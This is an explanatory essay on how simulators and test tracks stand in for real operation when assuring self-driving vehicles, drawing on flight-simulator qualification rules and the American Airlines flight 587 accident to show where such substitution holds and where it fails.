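# Simulation and Test Tracks as Substitutes for Real Operation in Assuring Autonomous Vehicles and Robots

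## Why tests stand in for real operation, and what that assumes

Developers of self-driving vehicles and robots do much of their testing in substitute environments, which take the place of real operating conditions. These include computer simulators and closed tracks, and many combine real and simulated elements, as when a real car brakes for a pedestrian who exists only in software. The system under test can be a piece of software, a single component, or the whole vehicle or robot. Its operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions, such as roads, weather, speeds and traffic, that its designers built it for. Developers and regulators want to know how the system will behave in its ODD. To infer that from a simulator or track result, they need an argument that behaviour in the test carries over to real operation. Pilot training, spacecraft software and car emissions testing have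 all depended on such arguments, some of which have failed.

### Why developers cannot simply drive

The simplest way to learn how safe a driverless car is would be to put it on the road and count the crashes, but deaths are rare per mile. In 2013, American roads saw 32,719 deaths over nearly 3 trillion miles, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far a fleet would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its fatality rate was no higher than that.

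Write F for the chance of a fatality in any one mile. The chance of driving n miles with none is (1 − F)ⁿ. Now suppose the fleet is exactly as deadly as human drivers, so that F = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. A clean record counts as evidence at the 95% level only if such a fleet would have no more than a 5% chance of producing it by luck. Setting (1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05, and using the fact that ln(1 − F) is almost exactly −F when F is tiny, gives

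n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F) ≈ ln(20) / F = 2.996 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles needed, even if no deaths occurred. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20%, rather than only setting an upper limit on it, requires observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Showing that a fleet is 20% safer than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, takes more than 11 billion miles.

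More common harms take fewer miles to assess. By the same formula, 3.9 million miles without a reported injury, or 1.6 million without a reported crash, would match the human rates. A larger fleet also shortens the wait in proportion to its size. Neither fact helps much when somebody has to make a decision about deaths before release. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, a review of 235 studies, that every mile driven on public roads before then exposes other people to the failures that the testing is meant to find.

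Software changes add a further difficulty. Simon Burton, a safety engineer at Bosch, gave a German version of the calculation in the University of York's *Are we nearly there yet?* (2020). To support a claim of 3.85 million km between collisions, a car must drive 11.6 million km without one, and it must start again after every change to the driving function or its environment. Starting again is probably too strict a requirement for a small change, but relaxing it requires an argument that the new version behaves like the old one in the respects that matter. The old version's driving record is not enough to show this.

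In a December 2025 discussion headed *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a contributor to the System Safety mailing list reasonably objected that the RAND arithmetic ignores everything about a car except its accident-free mileage. Nobody would develop such a vehicle without taking precautions that justify some confidence in advance, so it is more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to that confidence. The contributor also mentioned later work that allows for changes to the car or its use. These points make the RAND figures less severe, but the contributor conceded that strong claims remain hard to prove, and that confidence after safe driving depends heavily on how much confidence was justified beforehand. Much of that earlier confidence has to come from simulators and tracks. Kalra and Paddock themselves called for virtual testing, accelerated testing and other supplements to road driving,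 but warned that even these might not establish safety before release.

### What is real and what is simulated

Substitute environments differ in which parts of the world they replace. Lambertenghi and colleagues break a driving test into six components: the scenario (here meaning the road and the weather), the actors (other vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists), perception (the sensors and their output), localization (the estimate of the vehicle's position), actuation (steering, brakes, throttle and the resulting motion), and control hardware (the onboard computer and its driving software). Any of the six can be real or simulated. The usual arrangements, from least to most realistic, are roughly as follows.

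| Kind of test | Scenario | Actors | Perception | Localization | Actuation | Control hardware and software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-in-the-loop | Simulated | Simulated | Simulated | Simulated | Simulated | A model of the driving logic |
| Software-in-the-loop | Simulated | Simulated | Simulated | Simulated | Simulated | Real software, ordinary computer |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | Simulated | Simulated | Simulated, or real sensors facing an artificial scene | Simulated | Usually simulated | Real onboard computer |
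| Vehicle-in-the-loop | Real track or rollers, often with virtual additions | Virtual | Simulated or mixed | Often real | Real | Real |
| Test track | Real, but staged | Dummies, mock-up vehicles, scripted drivers | Real | Real | Real | Real |
| Supervised road trial | Real | Real | Real | Real | Real | Real, with a human ready to take over |

These labels are loose. Two laboratories can both report a hardware-in-the-loop test even if one uses a physical camera and the other feeds synthetic images straight to the computer, so Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend reporting each component separately. This matters most to readers of safety arguments, because the claim "we tested the real hardware" may cover the computer but not the brakes.

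More realistic tests are also harder to control, as Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) explain in *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*. A fully virtual test is cheap and potentially very repeatable, and engineers can monitor every part of it and stage accidents without hurting anyone. But it leaves out whatever nobody modelled, such as a bumpy surface, water on the equipment or a change of temperature. On a track, the sensor data are real and may include surprises, but engineers have less control, results are much harder to repeat, and faults are harder to locate. On public roads, engineers have no control over the conditions.

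Even the bottom row of the table contains some guesswork. When the human operator takes over from the car, nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. Developers later use a model of the next few seconds to judge whether the car would have crashed.

Adding physical equipment does not always bring a test closer to deployment. *Using simulation*, by Ryan, Fetcher and Imai, describes tests of a golf cart that used cameras, lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) and a neural network to control its speed. In one set-up, the real cart ran on rollers in a laboratory, facing a panel that showed a person or a car. The room was too short for normal driving distances, so the team scaled down the distances at which the cart should slow or stop. These shorter ranges were outside the conditions the hardware was built for, and the distance readings from the cart's vision sensors varied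 widely, although the sensors had been fairly accurate at the ranges in the original specification.

Across the whole table, tests can also be distinguished as closed-loop or open-loop. In a closed-loop test, the surroundings respond to what the system does. If the car brakes, the next camera image shows the pedestrian further away than if it had not braked. In an open-loop test, the system processes a fixed recording, and its decisions change nothing. A recording is enough to check whether a detector notices a pedestrian in each frame, but not whether the car would have stopped, because the recorded car moves as its original driver drove it. Small errors can also build up in a closed loop, where a late detection leads to a late manoeuvre and then to a view that no recording contains. Lambertenghi and colleagues cite several studies in which the two kinds of test disagreed about which inputs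 cause failures.

### How a simulated verdict goes wrong

The reality gap is the difference between what happens in a simulated test and what happens in the corresponding real one. Fidelity is a narrower term for how accurately a model reproduces chosen properties of the thing it represents. A simulator can have high fidelity for tyre grip and low fidelity for camera glare, so "high-fidelity" means little unless it refers to a named property. Validation means checking how well the simulator matches reality for a stated use, and the validated range is the set of conditions in which someone has made that comparison and found the match close enough. The most direct comparison is a paired test, which runs the same scenario once in the substitute environment and once physically.

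Differences between the test environment and real operation can produce two kinds of wrong result. A system may pass a test but fail in real operation, which is false confidence, or fail a test when it would have succeeded in real operation, which is a false alarm. Even small errors in reproducing real conditions can cause either one, depending on how close the test is to the boundary between passing and failing.

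The same error in a brake model can be harmless in one simulated test and produce false confidence in another. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second) towards a pedestrian standing in the road when its brakes take effect. Its stopping distance from that point is the square of its speed divided by twice its deceleration. If the simulated car decelerates at 8 metres per second squared, it stops in 12.1 metres. If the real car decelerates at only 7, it needs 13.8 metres. With the pedestrian 20 metres away, both cars stop in time. With the pedestrian 13 metres away, the simulated car stops about a metre short, but the real one hits the pedestrian at roughly 12 km/h. If the simulated brakes were instead weaker than the real ones, the 13-metre test would produce a false alarm.

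So evidence about one component may not settle much about the verdict. Of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed, 94% reported a procedure for measuring the gap or checking a remedy for it, but only 61 studies reported measurements from more than one of four groups: the match of sensor data, the behaviour of the driving system, the motion of the vehicle, and safety outcomes. A study can show that its synthetic images look more like photographs without showing that a car brakes at the same moment for both. Localization has had the least attention. The reviewers classed none of the studies as mainly about the localization gap, though seven included position estimation among their targets. Yet tests cannot reveal failures caused by position errors if the simulator gives the software its exact position.

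### The substitution step

Safety engineers set out their reasons for considering a system safe in an assurance case, or safety case. In the Claims-Arguments-Evidence notation, a claim is a statement about the system, such as "the car stops for pedestrians". Evidence is factual material, such as a test log, and an argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. Engineers split large claims into smaller ones until each is specific enough to check directly against evidence.

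Bloomfield and Netkachova (2014), in *Building Blocks for Assurance Cases*, analysed real assurance cases and reduced their reasoning to a few standard moves. Netkachova, Netkachov and Bloomfield (2015), in *Tool Support for Assurance Case Building Blocks*, list five. Decomposition splits a claim into parts, concretion makes a vague claim precise, calculation derives one value from others, and evidence incorporation attaches a result to the claim it directly supports. The fifth, substitution, replaces a claim about one object with a claim about an equivalent object. Supporting claim P about object X by substitution requires showing claim Q about object Y and adding a side-warrant, which states why and in which circumstances Q(Y) is equivalent to P(X).

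In the braking example, Q(Y) is the logged result that a particular version of the software, driving a simulated car at 50 km/h on a simulated dry road, stopped before reaching the pedestrian in every run. P(X) is the claim the developer wants to support, that the real car, running the same version, will stop before reaching a real pedestrian at that speed on a dry road. The side-warrant is that the simulated brakes, camera images and processing delays match the real ones closely enough that both cars stop or both hit the pedestrian. Paired tests on a track might support this. If those tests covered only dry asphalt, the warrant does not extend to wet roads, however many simulated wet runs the car has passed.

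A simulated car needs to be equivalent to the real one only in the details that affect the claim being tested. A simulated pedestrian can have a blank face, for example, if faces make no difference to braking. But somebody has to know which details make a difference, and with a learned perception system this is often unclear in advance.

*Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) separates a measured claim, which states what the evidence is, from a useful claim, which states what the evidence means. "The software passed all 10,000 simulated runs" is a measured claim. "The car will stop for pedestrians in the city" is a useful claim, and it goes beyond the first in two ways, from simulated runs to real ones and from the runs somebody chose to all the situations the car will meet in the city. A report that moves straight from the first claim to the second has substituted simulation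 for real operation without justifying it.

A real collision in a scenario that was tested in simulation is evidence against the claim that the car is safe there. Doubt about the simulator's fidelity is a weaker objection, because it only removes the reason for believing the claim, and the car may still be safe. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues list insufficient fidelity among these weaker doubts, and suggest answering it with simulations at several levels of fidelity and physical trials aimed at the aspect in question. Applying track results to a public road, or results from last month's software to this month's, requires the same kind of inference.

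### Four uses of a test result

How closely a test must match real operation depends on what the result is for. Finding faults requires the least close match. An engineer can check each simulated failure against the code or repeat it on a track, so a false alarm wastes time but doesn't compromise safety, and even a crude simulator is useful if a fair share of the failures it finds are real. Burton recommends simulation and component tests for rare cases and for scenarios too dangerous to stage, and expects real-world tests to be better at exposing frequent problems and those that emerge only when all the components work together. Engineers can't conclude anything from a run without failures on a simulator that is only good enough for finding faults. For example, a simulator that doesn't model dirt on sensors will never reveal a fault that dirt causes.

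Comparing two versions of the software assumes instead that the version that does better in the simulator also does better on the road. An error that affects both versions may not matter. If the simulated brakes are too strong, for example, both versions will look better than they are, but their ranking may still be correct. The ranking becomes unreliable when the error favours one version, as when the new version relies more on lidar and the simulated lidar is less noisy than the real one. Comparison also requires repeatable runs. In the golf-cart project, Ryan and colleagues found that the fully virtual simulator processed only about 57 seconds of real-time data per minute, and its timing varied from test to test. If version B did better than version A in that simulator, the difference could have come from the timing rather than the software change.

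A pass-or-fail decision depends on individual results near the threshold. In this setting, an error common to all versions matters a great deal, as the pedestrian at 13 metres shows, and false passes are less tolerable than false alarms. A regulator can tolerate some false alarms because the manufacturer has every reason to investigate them and ask for a physical test, whereas nobody has the same incentive to investigate a false pass. The simulator therefore has to match reality in the particular scenarios being decided, and good average agreement across many easy scenarios is weak evidence that it does.

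Estimating risk is the most demanding use. It requires correct verdicts, especially about rare failures, and the operational profile, meaning how often each kind of situation occurs in real use. Suppose the real car would crash in 11 of 10,000 dangerous encounters, and the simulator reproduces one of those crashes but wrongly passes the other ten. The simulator agrees with reality in 99.9% of cases, yet it understates the risk by a factor of 11. Finding this error would require comparing the simulator with reality on the failures themselves, which might not occur even in 275 million miles of driving.

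## How flight simulators are qualified against flight-test data

An airline pilot can complete the training and checks for a new type of aircraft entirely in a simulator, so that the pilot's first flight in the real aircraft is an airline service. The examiner has seen the pilot fly only the simulator and has to assume that the pilot will handle the aircraft in the same way. To support this assumption, aviation regulators compare each simulator with recordings of the real aircraft in flight, a process known as qualification. The pilot being examined corresponds to the software being tested in a driverless car.

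### How simulator time replaced flying time

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, allowed simulators to replace flying in stages. According to the FAA's *Advanced Simulation* (1980), airlines could from 1954 carry out all but four manoeuvres of a pilot's proficiency check in a simulator. Simulators without a view out of the window were little use for practising visual approaches or an engine failure on take-off. Attachments that provided this view went on sale in the late 1960s. After a rule change in December 1973, a pilot needed only about an hour and a half of training in the air for an airline transport certificate, spent on landings, a few other manoeuvres and getting the feel of the aircraft. From 1978, landings in an approved simulator could also count towards the recent experience pilots must maintain.

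The Advanced Simulation Plan of 1980 removed most of the remaining flying from pilot training and checking. Phase I continued the existing landing programme. In Phase II, experienced pilots could move to a similar aircraft, or from co-pilot to captain, by doing all their training and checking in a simulator, followed by a four-hour course of simulated airline flights. Phase III left only three things for the real aircraft: training while it was parked, a check on an airline route, and supervised experience in service. Each phase required a better simulator than the last. The FAA said Phase III needed high fidelity because it covered a wide range of training and because candidates might have little experience. A pilot with thousands of hours in similar aircraft can compensate for some of a simulator's faults, but a new pilot may assume that the real aircraft behaves the same way.

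There were strong reasons for the change. American airlines had had 67 training accidents since 1962, six of them fatal, and the FAA estimated that full adoption would save over 73 million gallons of fuel a year. Simulators could also present situations too dangerous to stage in a real aircraft, such as wind shear or a tyre bursting on landing. The FAA cited the success of the landing programme, operational studies with the industry and a review of the technology as evidence that the simulators were good enough. Moving in stages let the FAA see how one group of pilots fared before it admitted a less experienced one.

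The draft rule set a fixed limit of 150 milliseconds for the response of the motion, visual and instrument systems in Phase II. During the consultation, a commenter objected that the simulator should respond as quickly or slowly as the aircraft does, and the FAA agreed. By the time the FAA (2006) wrote separate simulator rules, most major airlines did most or all of their training and checking in simulators.

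### What each level may be used for

Those separate rules are Part 60 of the American aviation regulations, *Flight Simulation Training Device Initial and Continuing Qualification and Use*, which the government keeps up to date online in the eCFR. American and European regulators currently divide full flight simulators into Levels A to D. *Certification Specifications for Aeroplane Flight Simulation Training Devices* (2018), from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), defines a full flight simulator as a full-size replica of a particular cockpit, with an outside view and a motion system. Simpler devices, some with no motion or outside view, have their own categories.

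The letters A to D developed from the 1980 plan. The FAA's advisory circular *AC 120-40B* (1991) grouped the older visual and non-visual simulators in a basic level below Phases I, II and III. These four levels correspond to today's A, B, C and D. Under Part 60, each level has its own list of tasks, of which these are examples.

| Task | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
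| Engine start, instrument approaches, system failures | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Engine failure during take-off | If the device simulates it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Taxiing, normal take-off, landing | No | Recurrent training only | Yes | Yes |
| Recovery from extreme attitudes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Full stall | No | No | If separately qualified | If separately qualified |

A Level A simulator can therefore be acceptable for practising a hydraulic failure but not a landing. Levels C and D permit the same tasks but require the simulator to pass different tests. If a simulator fails the sound tests for Level D, for instance, the FAA may qualify it at Level C. A permitted task can also have limits. For example, pilots may practise recovering from unusual attitudes only in the part of the flight envelope (the range of speeds, attitudes and loads) that validation data support.

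In 2026 Europe adopted Regulation (EU) 2026/781, which will replace the levels. It applies from 30 April 2028, and the 2018 specifications remain in force until then. According to EASA's *Flight Simulation Training Devices (FSTD)*, each device will have a "capability signature", a standard list of its features with a fidelity level for each. Training organisations will also have the option of a "task-to-tool" method, in which they look up the features and fidelity that a training task needs and choose a device that has them. The new specifications also cover touchscreen cockpits and extended-reality headsets, which do not fit easily into the old categories.

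The idea comes from the *Manual of Criteria for the Qualification of Flight Simulation Training Devices* (2015), often called Doc 9625, from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency. The manual has seven standard device types. It also has what the document library standart.aero describes as an "à la carte" route, which derives the required features from a list of training tasks. ICAO recounts in the foreword that the FAA asked the Royal Aeronautical Society in 2005 to consider leading an international review of the manual's criteria. The American rules nevertheless still use the four letters.

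A signature is more informative than a letter because it can show that a device has an accurate flight model but no motion system. But the new method also relies more on the table that links tasks to features. If that table understates the motion a pilot needs for a task, an operator can follow the method correctly and still choose an inadequate device.

### Collecting the flight data

To qualify a simulator under Part 60, its sponsor (the organisation responsible for it) must give the FAA the aircraft manufacturer's flight-test data. The sponsor may add data from other suppliers that followed proper flight-test methods. For each manoeuvre, the test plan must cover the pilot's control inputs, the weather, the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity, and anything else needed to recreate the flight in the simulator. The sponsor may correct known calibration errors if it explains the corrections,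 but must not otherwise adjust the data. The FAA has refused submissions from inexperienced suppliers, whose data were often irrelevant, badly marked or vague about how the manoeuvre began.

The recordings are an independent referent, something outside the simulator that it has to match. If pilots only compared one simulator with another, both could contain the same mistake. The referent isn't fully independent, however, because engineers use flight data to build the simulator's model as well as to check it. A model could therefore match the recorded manoeuvres well and be wrong between them. Part 60 forbids a simulator whose mathematics is correct "only at the validation test points". A list of passed tests cannot prove that a sponsor has obeyed this rule, because the tests cover only those points.

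Flight data are also sometimes too expensive or difficult to collect. For small changes to an aircraft, the FAA may accept results from the manufacturer's engineering simulator, provided that flight tests have validated its original models. The tolerance is then generally 40% of the usual figure, such as 1.2 knots of airspeed instead of 3, because the training simulator runs the same models as the engineering simulator and should give almost identical results. Agreement between the two simulators shows that the sponsor has installed the model correctly. The evidence that the model itself is right comes from the earlier flight tests and the manufacturer's record of predicting such changes.

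Level C and D simulators must also reproduce the stopping distance on wet and icy runways to within 200 feet or 10%. The reference figure may come from a flight test or the manufacturer's performance manual, or it may be calculated from a dry-runway test using assumed braking coefficients for the wet or icy surface. A pass against a calculated figure is weaker evidence than a pass on a dry runway, where the sponsor must compare the simulator with a measured stop, at least for a heavily loaded aircraft.

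Crews begin training for a new aircraft months before the first one enters service, so the FAA can give a simulator interim qualification based on predicted data backed by a limited set of flight tests. Interim qualification normally ends after two years, and the sponsor must apply for full qualification within twelve months of the manufacturer releasing its final data.

The sponsor collects all the comparisons in a Qualification Test Guide. For each test, the guide gives the starting conditions, instructions, the permitted error, the aircraft's data and the simulator's result, laid out so that an inspector can compare the last two. If the sponsor runs the tests at the factory, it must repeat at least a third of them where the simulator will be used. After the FAA witnesses the tests it selected and issues the qualification, the completed guide becomes the Master Qualification Test Guide,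 the baseline for every later check.

### One take-off, in the aircraft and in the simulator

The tests in the guide are called objective tests, and each one pairs a test of the aircraft with a test of the simulator. The FAA's *Flight Simulation Training Device Qualification Standards for Extended Envelope and Adverse Weather* (2016) lists their tolerances in a long table.

For a normal take-off, the sponsor needs two flight recordings, one near the maximum weight and one with a light aircraft whose centre of gravity is towards the tail. Each runs from the release of the brakes to a height of at least 200 feet. The simulator then makes the same take-off. For Levels C and D, a program must be able to run the tests automatically, though it must also be possible to run them by hand. The simulator has to stay within these limits:

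- airspeed: 3 knots either way
- pitch angle (how far the nose points above the horizon): 1.5 degrees
- angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air): 1.5 degrees
- height: 20 feet, or 6 metres

If the pilot's controls are mechanically connected to the control surfaces, so that the pilot feels the air loads, the force on the control column must also match to within 5 pounds or 10%.

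The next table shows two simulators at the same moment, a few seconds after lift-off. The tolerances are real, but the other figures are invented for illustration.

| Quantity | Aircraft | Simulator 1 | Error | Simulator 2 | Error | Permitted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airspeed (knots) | 160.0 | 161.8 | +1.8 | 158.5 | −1.5 | ±3 |
| Pitch angle (degrees) | 14.0 | 14.9 | +0.9 | 14.4 | +0.4 | ±1.5 |
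| Angle of attack (degrees) | 8.0 | 8.6 | +0.6 | 8.5 | +0.5 | ±1.5 |
| Height (feet) | 100 | 109 | +9 | 127 | +27 | ±20 |

Simulator 1 is within every limit at this moment. Simulator 2 is closer to the aircraft on speed and both angles, but it is 27 feet too high and fails. An average across the four quantities might have hidden the error. The aircraft is climbing at an angle of about 6 degrees (its pitch angle minus its angle of attack). At 160 knots, or 270 feet per second, it gains roughly 28 feet every second, so Simulator 2 is behaving as if it had left the runway about a second early. A pilot who trained in it might expect the aircraft to lift off sooner than it does.

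The inspector looks at the whole recording, not just one moment. A simulator that matched the aircraft at 200 feet but went outside the limits during the climb would still have a problem. Where a perfect match throughout is difficult or impossible, the sponsor has to justify the difference by comparing other related quantities.

The limits are public before anybody runs the simulator, so a sponsor cannot decide how much error is acceptable after seeing the results. The FAA's guidance still leaves room for judgement. A test fails when the result "clearly" falls outside the tolerance, and inspectors may consider how the crew flew the original test and how the data were gathered. If there is a problem, they may repeat the test, amend the guide or qualify the simulator at a lower level that its results support. A lower level would not help Simulator 2, because the take-off limits are the same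 at all four levels.

Other tests concern how the aircraft moves. In the short-period test, a brief disturbance sets the nose oscillating quickly up and down. The simulator must match the aircraft's vertical acceleration to within 0.1 g, and either its pitch angle to within 1.5 degrees or its pitch rate to within 2 degrees per second. A simulator that reproduces a take-off within limits could still fail this test if it settled too slowly after a gust. The FAA checks the feel of the controls separately, by displacing them, letting go and timing the oscillations that follow. The timing may be off by 10% for the first part of the response and by more with each later cycle.

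The relationship between these tolerances and what pilots learn is less clear. The FAA says it allows tolerances because mathematical models and flight data are often inexact. That is a reason to accept some error, but it doesn't show how much error is harmless in training. A test of that would compare how pilots fly the aircraft after training in simulators of different accuracy. Passing the objective tests shows that the simulator is like the aircraft in the ways measured, but showing that it trains competent pilots takes separate evidence. Beyond the stall, a simulator qualified for full-stall training only has to show the correct trend, without meeting a numerical tolerance.

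### What pilots check, and what the certificate covers

Pilots also judge the simulator by flying it. The sponsor appoints pilots qualified on the aircraft, or on a similar one if the type is new, and they fly every task listed for the level requested. They must be satisfied that the simulator performs and handles like the aircraft "within the normal operating envelope", and the sponsor must note any exceptions. An FAA pilot then makes a separate assessment. In Europe, EASA's 2018 specifications also require both kinds of test.

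These subjective tests can reveal problems that separate recordings would miss, such as runway lights that jitter distractingly or a visual scene that makes it hard to judge the rate of descent. They also give some protection against a model that is accurate only at the test points, because the pilots fly through the conditions in between. But pilots can compare the simulator only with what they remember. Most have never experienced the rarest emergencies in the real aircraft, so their approval of how the simulator reproduces them may mean only that it behaved as they expected.

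If the simulator passes, the FAA issues a Statement of Qualification. It identifies the make, model and series of aircraft, configuration details such as the engine model, the simulator's level, and the tasks for which it may be used. It also lists exclusions. For example, if the sponsor did not seek approval for wind-shear training, the simulator may not be used for it, regardless of its level. Adding a task later requires another evaluation, at least of the parts relevant to that task.

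An airline needs a further approval before it can train anyone in a simulator. Under the rules in eCFR's *Training program*, the FAA must approve each device specifically for that airline's programme and for the type of aircraft, including the variant where that matters. The FAA therefore assesses how closely a simulator matches the aircraft separately from its use in a training course.

### How a simulator keeps or loses its approval

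A simulator can stop matching the aircraft as its parts wear or its software changes, so someone must do a functional check within the 24 hours before it is used. The sponsor inspects it four times a year and completes all the appropriate objective tests annually. The FAA normally returns every 12 months, but it can extend the interval to as much as 36 months for a sponsor with a good enough quality system. In a typical four-hour visit, inspectors spend the first third running about 8 to 15 objective tests and the rest flying a sample of tasks. They may also arrive without notice.

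At these visits, inspectors can compare new results with those in the master guide as well as with the aircraft. A simulator that was 1 knot too fast at its first evaluation and is now 2.5 knots too fast is still within the take-off limit, but its behaviour has changed. The comparison with the master guide has no fixed tolerance, and the FAA advises investigating any difference that ordinary variation between runs cannot explain.

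A simulator is usually held to the standard under which it first qualified. American simulators qualified before 31 May 2016 do not have to meet the newer test requirements if they still meet their old ones, and EASA also bases recurrent evaluations on the version of its specifications used when the simulator first qualified. This spares owners from rebuilding simulators whenever the rules change, but two simulators qualified at the same level may have passed different tests. The FAA can order changes to older simulators where flight safety requires it.

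Some events end the qualification automatically, including a missed inspection, the loss of the master guide if the sponsor does not replace it within 30 days, and moving the simulator to a different location, "regardless of distance". The FAA then decides how much of the original evaluation to repeat, if any. A broken part bars the simulator only from tasks that need that part, and the sponsor normally has 30 days to repair it.

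A simulator can keep its approval after a deliberate modification, but the sponsor must tell the FAA before using the modified simulator and normally wait up to 21 days for an objection. The sponsor must also rerun every objective test the modification affects and put the new results in the master guide. Routine changes that do not affect flight behaviour or the approved tests are exempt.

A simulator can also become outdated when the real world changes. When an airport opens a new runway, the sponsor has 90 days to update a simulated version of that airport, and 45 days for new approach lights. If a more powerful engine has a thrust rating at least 5% above the highest already validated, the guide must include flight-test data for the new rating, unless flight tests have confirmed that the increase doesn't change the aircraft's flight characteristics.

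Changes to an aircraft's computers, like changes to a driverless car's, raise the question of how much testing to repeat. Under the FAA's guidance on avionics, the answer depends on how the change affects each test. If the new version has no effect on a test, the old flight data can be used, though the manufacturer or supplier should justify that conclusion if the changed system influences how the aircraft flies. If the effect is small and the change adds no new function, the old data should be supplemented with results from the manufacturer's engineering simulator. A change that significantly alters the aircraft's response, or adds a function, generally calls for new flight-test data, except where the aircraft's certification did not require fully instrumented flight tests of the change.

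## Flight training outside the simulator's data, and the limits of the aviation precedent

A simulator's qualification covers listed tasks, but an airline can program it to simulate maneuvers that no test aircraft has flown. American Airlines did this in the 1990s, when it began training pilots to recover from extreme bank angles. On 12 November 2001, one of those pilots was flying American Airlines flight 587, an Airbus A300-600, out of New York. He reacted to minor turbulence by pushing hard on alternate rudder pedals, and the tail fin broke off. The crash killed all 260 people aboard and five on the ground.

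### The exercise and the accident

American had good reasons to start the training. A review of accidents to large airliners between 1987 and 1996 had found loss of control to be the leading cause. Yet airline pilots generally got no practice recovering from an upset, meaning an unintended steep bank or pitch. The FAA issued guidance on such training in 1995 but left each airline to check that its simulators could support the manoeuvres.

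The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, later examined one exercise. According to its report, *In-Flight Separation of Vertical Stabilizer* (2004), the instructor told pilots they were taking off behind a heavy jet and warned them about its wake. The simulator then rolled about 10 degrees one way and more than 90 degrees the other. To make sure it rolled that far, the airline had programmed it to disable the pilot's roll and rudder controls until the bank reached 50 degrees or ten seconds had passed. Pilots didn't know this, and instructors told them to react quickly. Some instructors also recommended using a little rudder.

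The real aircraft would have behaved differently from the simulator. When pilots of large airliners reported wake encounters, they usually estimated the bank at 30 degrees or less and never at more than 60. The real controls would also have worked from the start. At 240 knots the A300-600's rudder pedals should move no more than 7.9 degrees, but in the simulator they moved between 10.3 and 18.9 degrees under full pressure, because the software made the control cables too stretchy. The simulator also could not reproduce the sideways forces that large rudder inputs cause.

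In 2002, six pilots repeated the exercise for the investigators, using four prescribed techniques that ranged from partial wheel with no rudder to full wheel with full rudder. The average maximum bank was between 104 and 107 degrees for every technique. A trainee therefore had little chance of discovering that rudder was unnecessary, let alone that too much of it was dangerous.

American told the investigators that its exercises had stayed within valid simulator data and that it had not altered the manufacturers' aerodynamic tables. Even if this was true, checking the tables would not have exposed the problem, because the programmed roll and the disabled controls overrode them. The FAA had evaluated the airline's A300 simulator about two months before the accident but could not check the extreme attitudes, because the manufacturers had supplied no flight-test data for them.

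The first officer of flight 587 had been through this simulator training four times. His aircraft took off behind a Japan Air Lines Boeing 747 and flew into its wake twice. The aircraft was already banked 23 degrees to the left at the second encounter, which would have rolled it about 10 degrees further. He turned the control wheel to the right and pressed the right rudder pedal, then made five more full rudder inputs, alternating sides, in 6.5 seconds. The inputs built up the sideslip (the angle between the aircraft's heading and its path through the air) until the load on the fin was about twice the highest that designers expect in service. If he had stopped at any point before the fin broke, the aircraft's natural stability would have straightened it.

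The NTSB gave the probable cause as the loss of the fin under loads created by the first officer's "unnecessary and excessive rudder pedal inputs". It listed as contributing factors the design of the A300-600's rudder system, which was unusually sensitive at high speed, and elements of American's training programme. It found only that the simulator exercise "could have" given him an exaggerated idea of wake turbulence and taught him control strategies that would produce a surprising response in flight. The board also found that he tended to overreact to wakes.

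There is some direct evidence that the training influenced him. A captain who flew with him in 1997 recalled him responding to a wake with rapid, full, alternating rudder inputs and insisting that the programme taught this. But he had attended the classroom course in March of that year and did not start the simulator training until November. He may have been thinking of the classroom material, which presented the rudder as the most effective roll control at high angles of attack.

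Two of the five board members wanted the training listed ahead of the rudder design. They argued that investigators had found no unusual rudder use by the first officer before the training, and that the rudder system had given no trouble in about 16 million hours. The second argument is weak. The NTSB's list of incidents included a 1991 flight in which the crew of an A310 operated by the German airline Interflug made alternating rudder inputs, and the load on the fin exceeded its design maximum. That flight took place before American began developing its training programme in 1996.

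Trainers use the term "negative training" for training that makes people perform worse in operation than they would have with none. More realistic equipment does not always prevent it. The NTSB suggested that simulators without motion, or even simple computer displays, might be better for teaching pilots about upsets because they were less likely to teach something false. American kept using its simulators but changed the exercise. Instructors began freezing the simulator in an unusual attitude and discussing it before the pilot recovered, and they stopped mentioning a heavy jet.

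### Extending the simulator into the stall

A simulator's aerodynamic model can still be accurate in a steep bank, because the forces on an aircraft depend mainly on its speed, angle of attack and sideslip, and all three can be ordinary at 90 degrees of bank. SUPRA, a European research project on simulating upset recovery, began with the unusual-attitude exercises in the industry's own training aid. According to SUPRA's *Final Report Summary*, these exercises all stayed inside the validated flight envelope, but stalls and spins went outside it.

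In a stall, the angle of attack becomes so large that the airflow separates from the wing. Normally, when an aircraft rolls, the descending wing meets the air at a larger angle and produces more lift, which slows, or damps, the roll. Beyond the stall, a larger angle can mean less lift, so the roll may speed up. A model that extrapolates from normal flight can therefore predict a gentle response where the real aircraft would roll abruptly. The International Committee for Aviation Training in Extended Envelopes (ICATEE, 2009), a working group of industry and government specialists, reviewed the models used in Level D simulators and found that they lacked damping data in and beyond the stall and did not represent differences between the two wings in detail. Fidelity also varied from one simulator to another.

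The 2009 crash of Colgan Air flight 3407, whose pilot responded wrongly to a stall warning, added to the pressure for change, and in 2010 Congress made stall and upset training compulsory for airline pilots. In its 2016 amendment to Part 60, the FAA acknowledged that poor simulator fidelity, or an inability to support certain training tasks, may have contributed to several accidents, including those of flights 587 and 3407. Before the amendment, the simulator stall tests had mostly checked the speed at which the aircraft stalled and covered little of how it handled afterwards.

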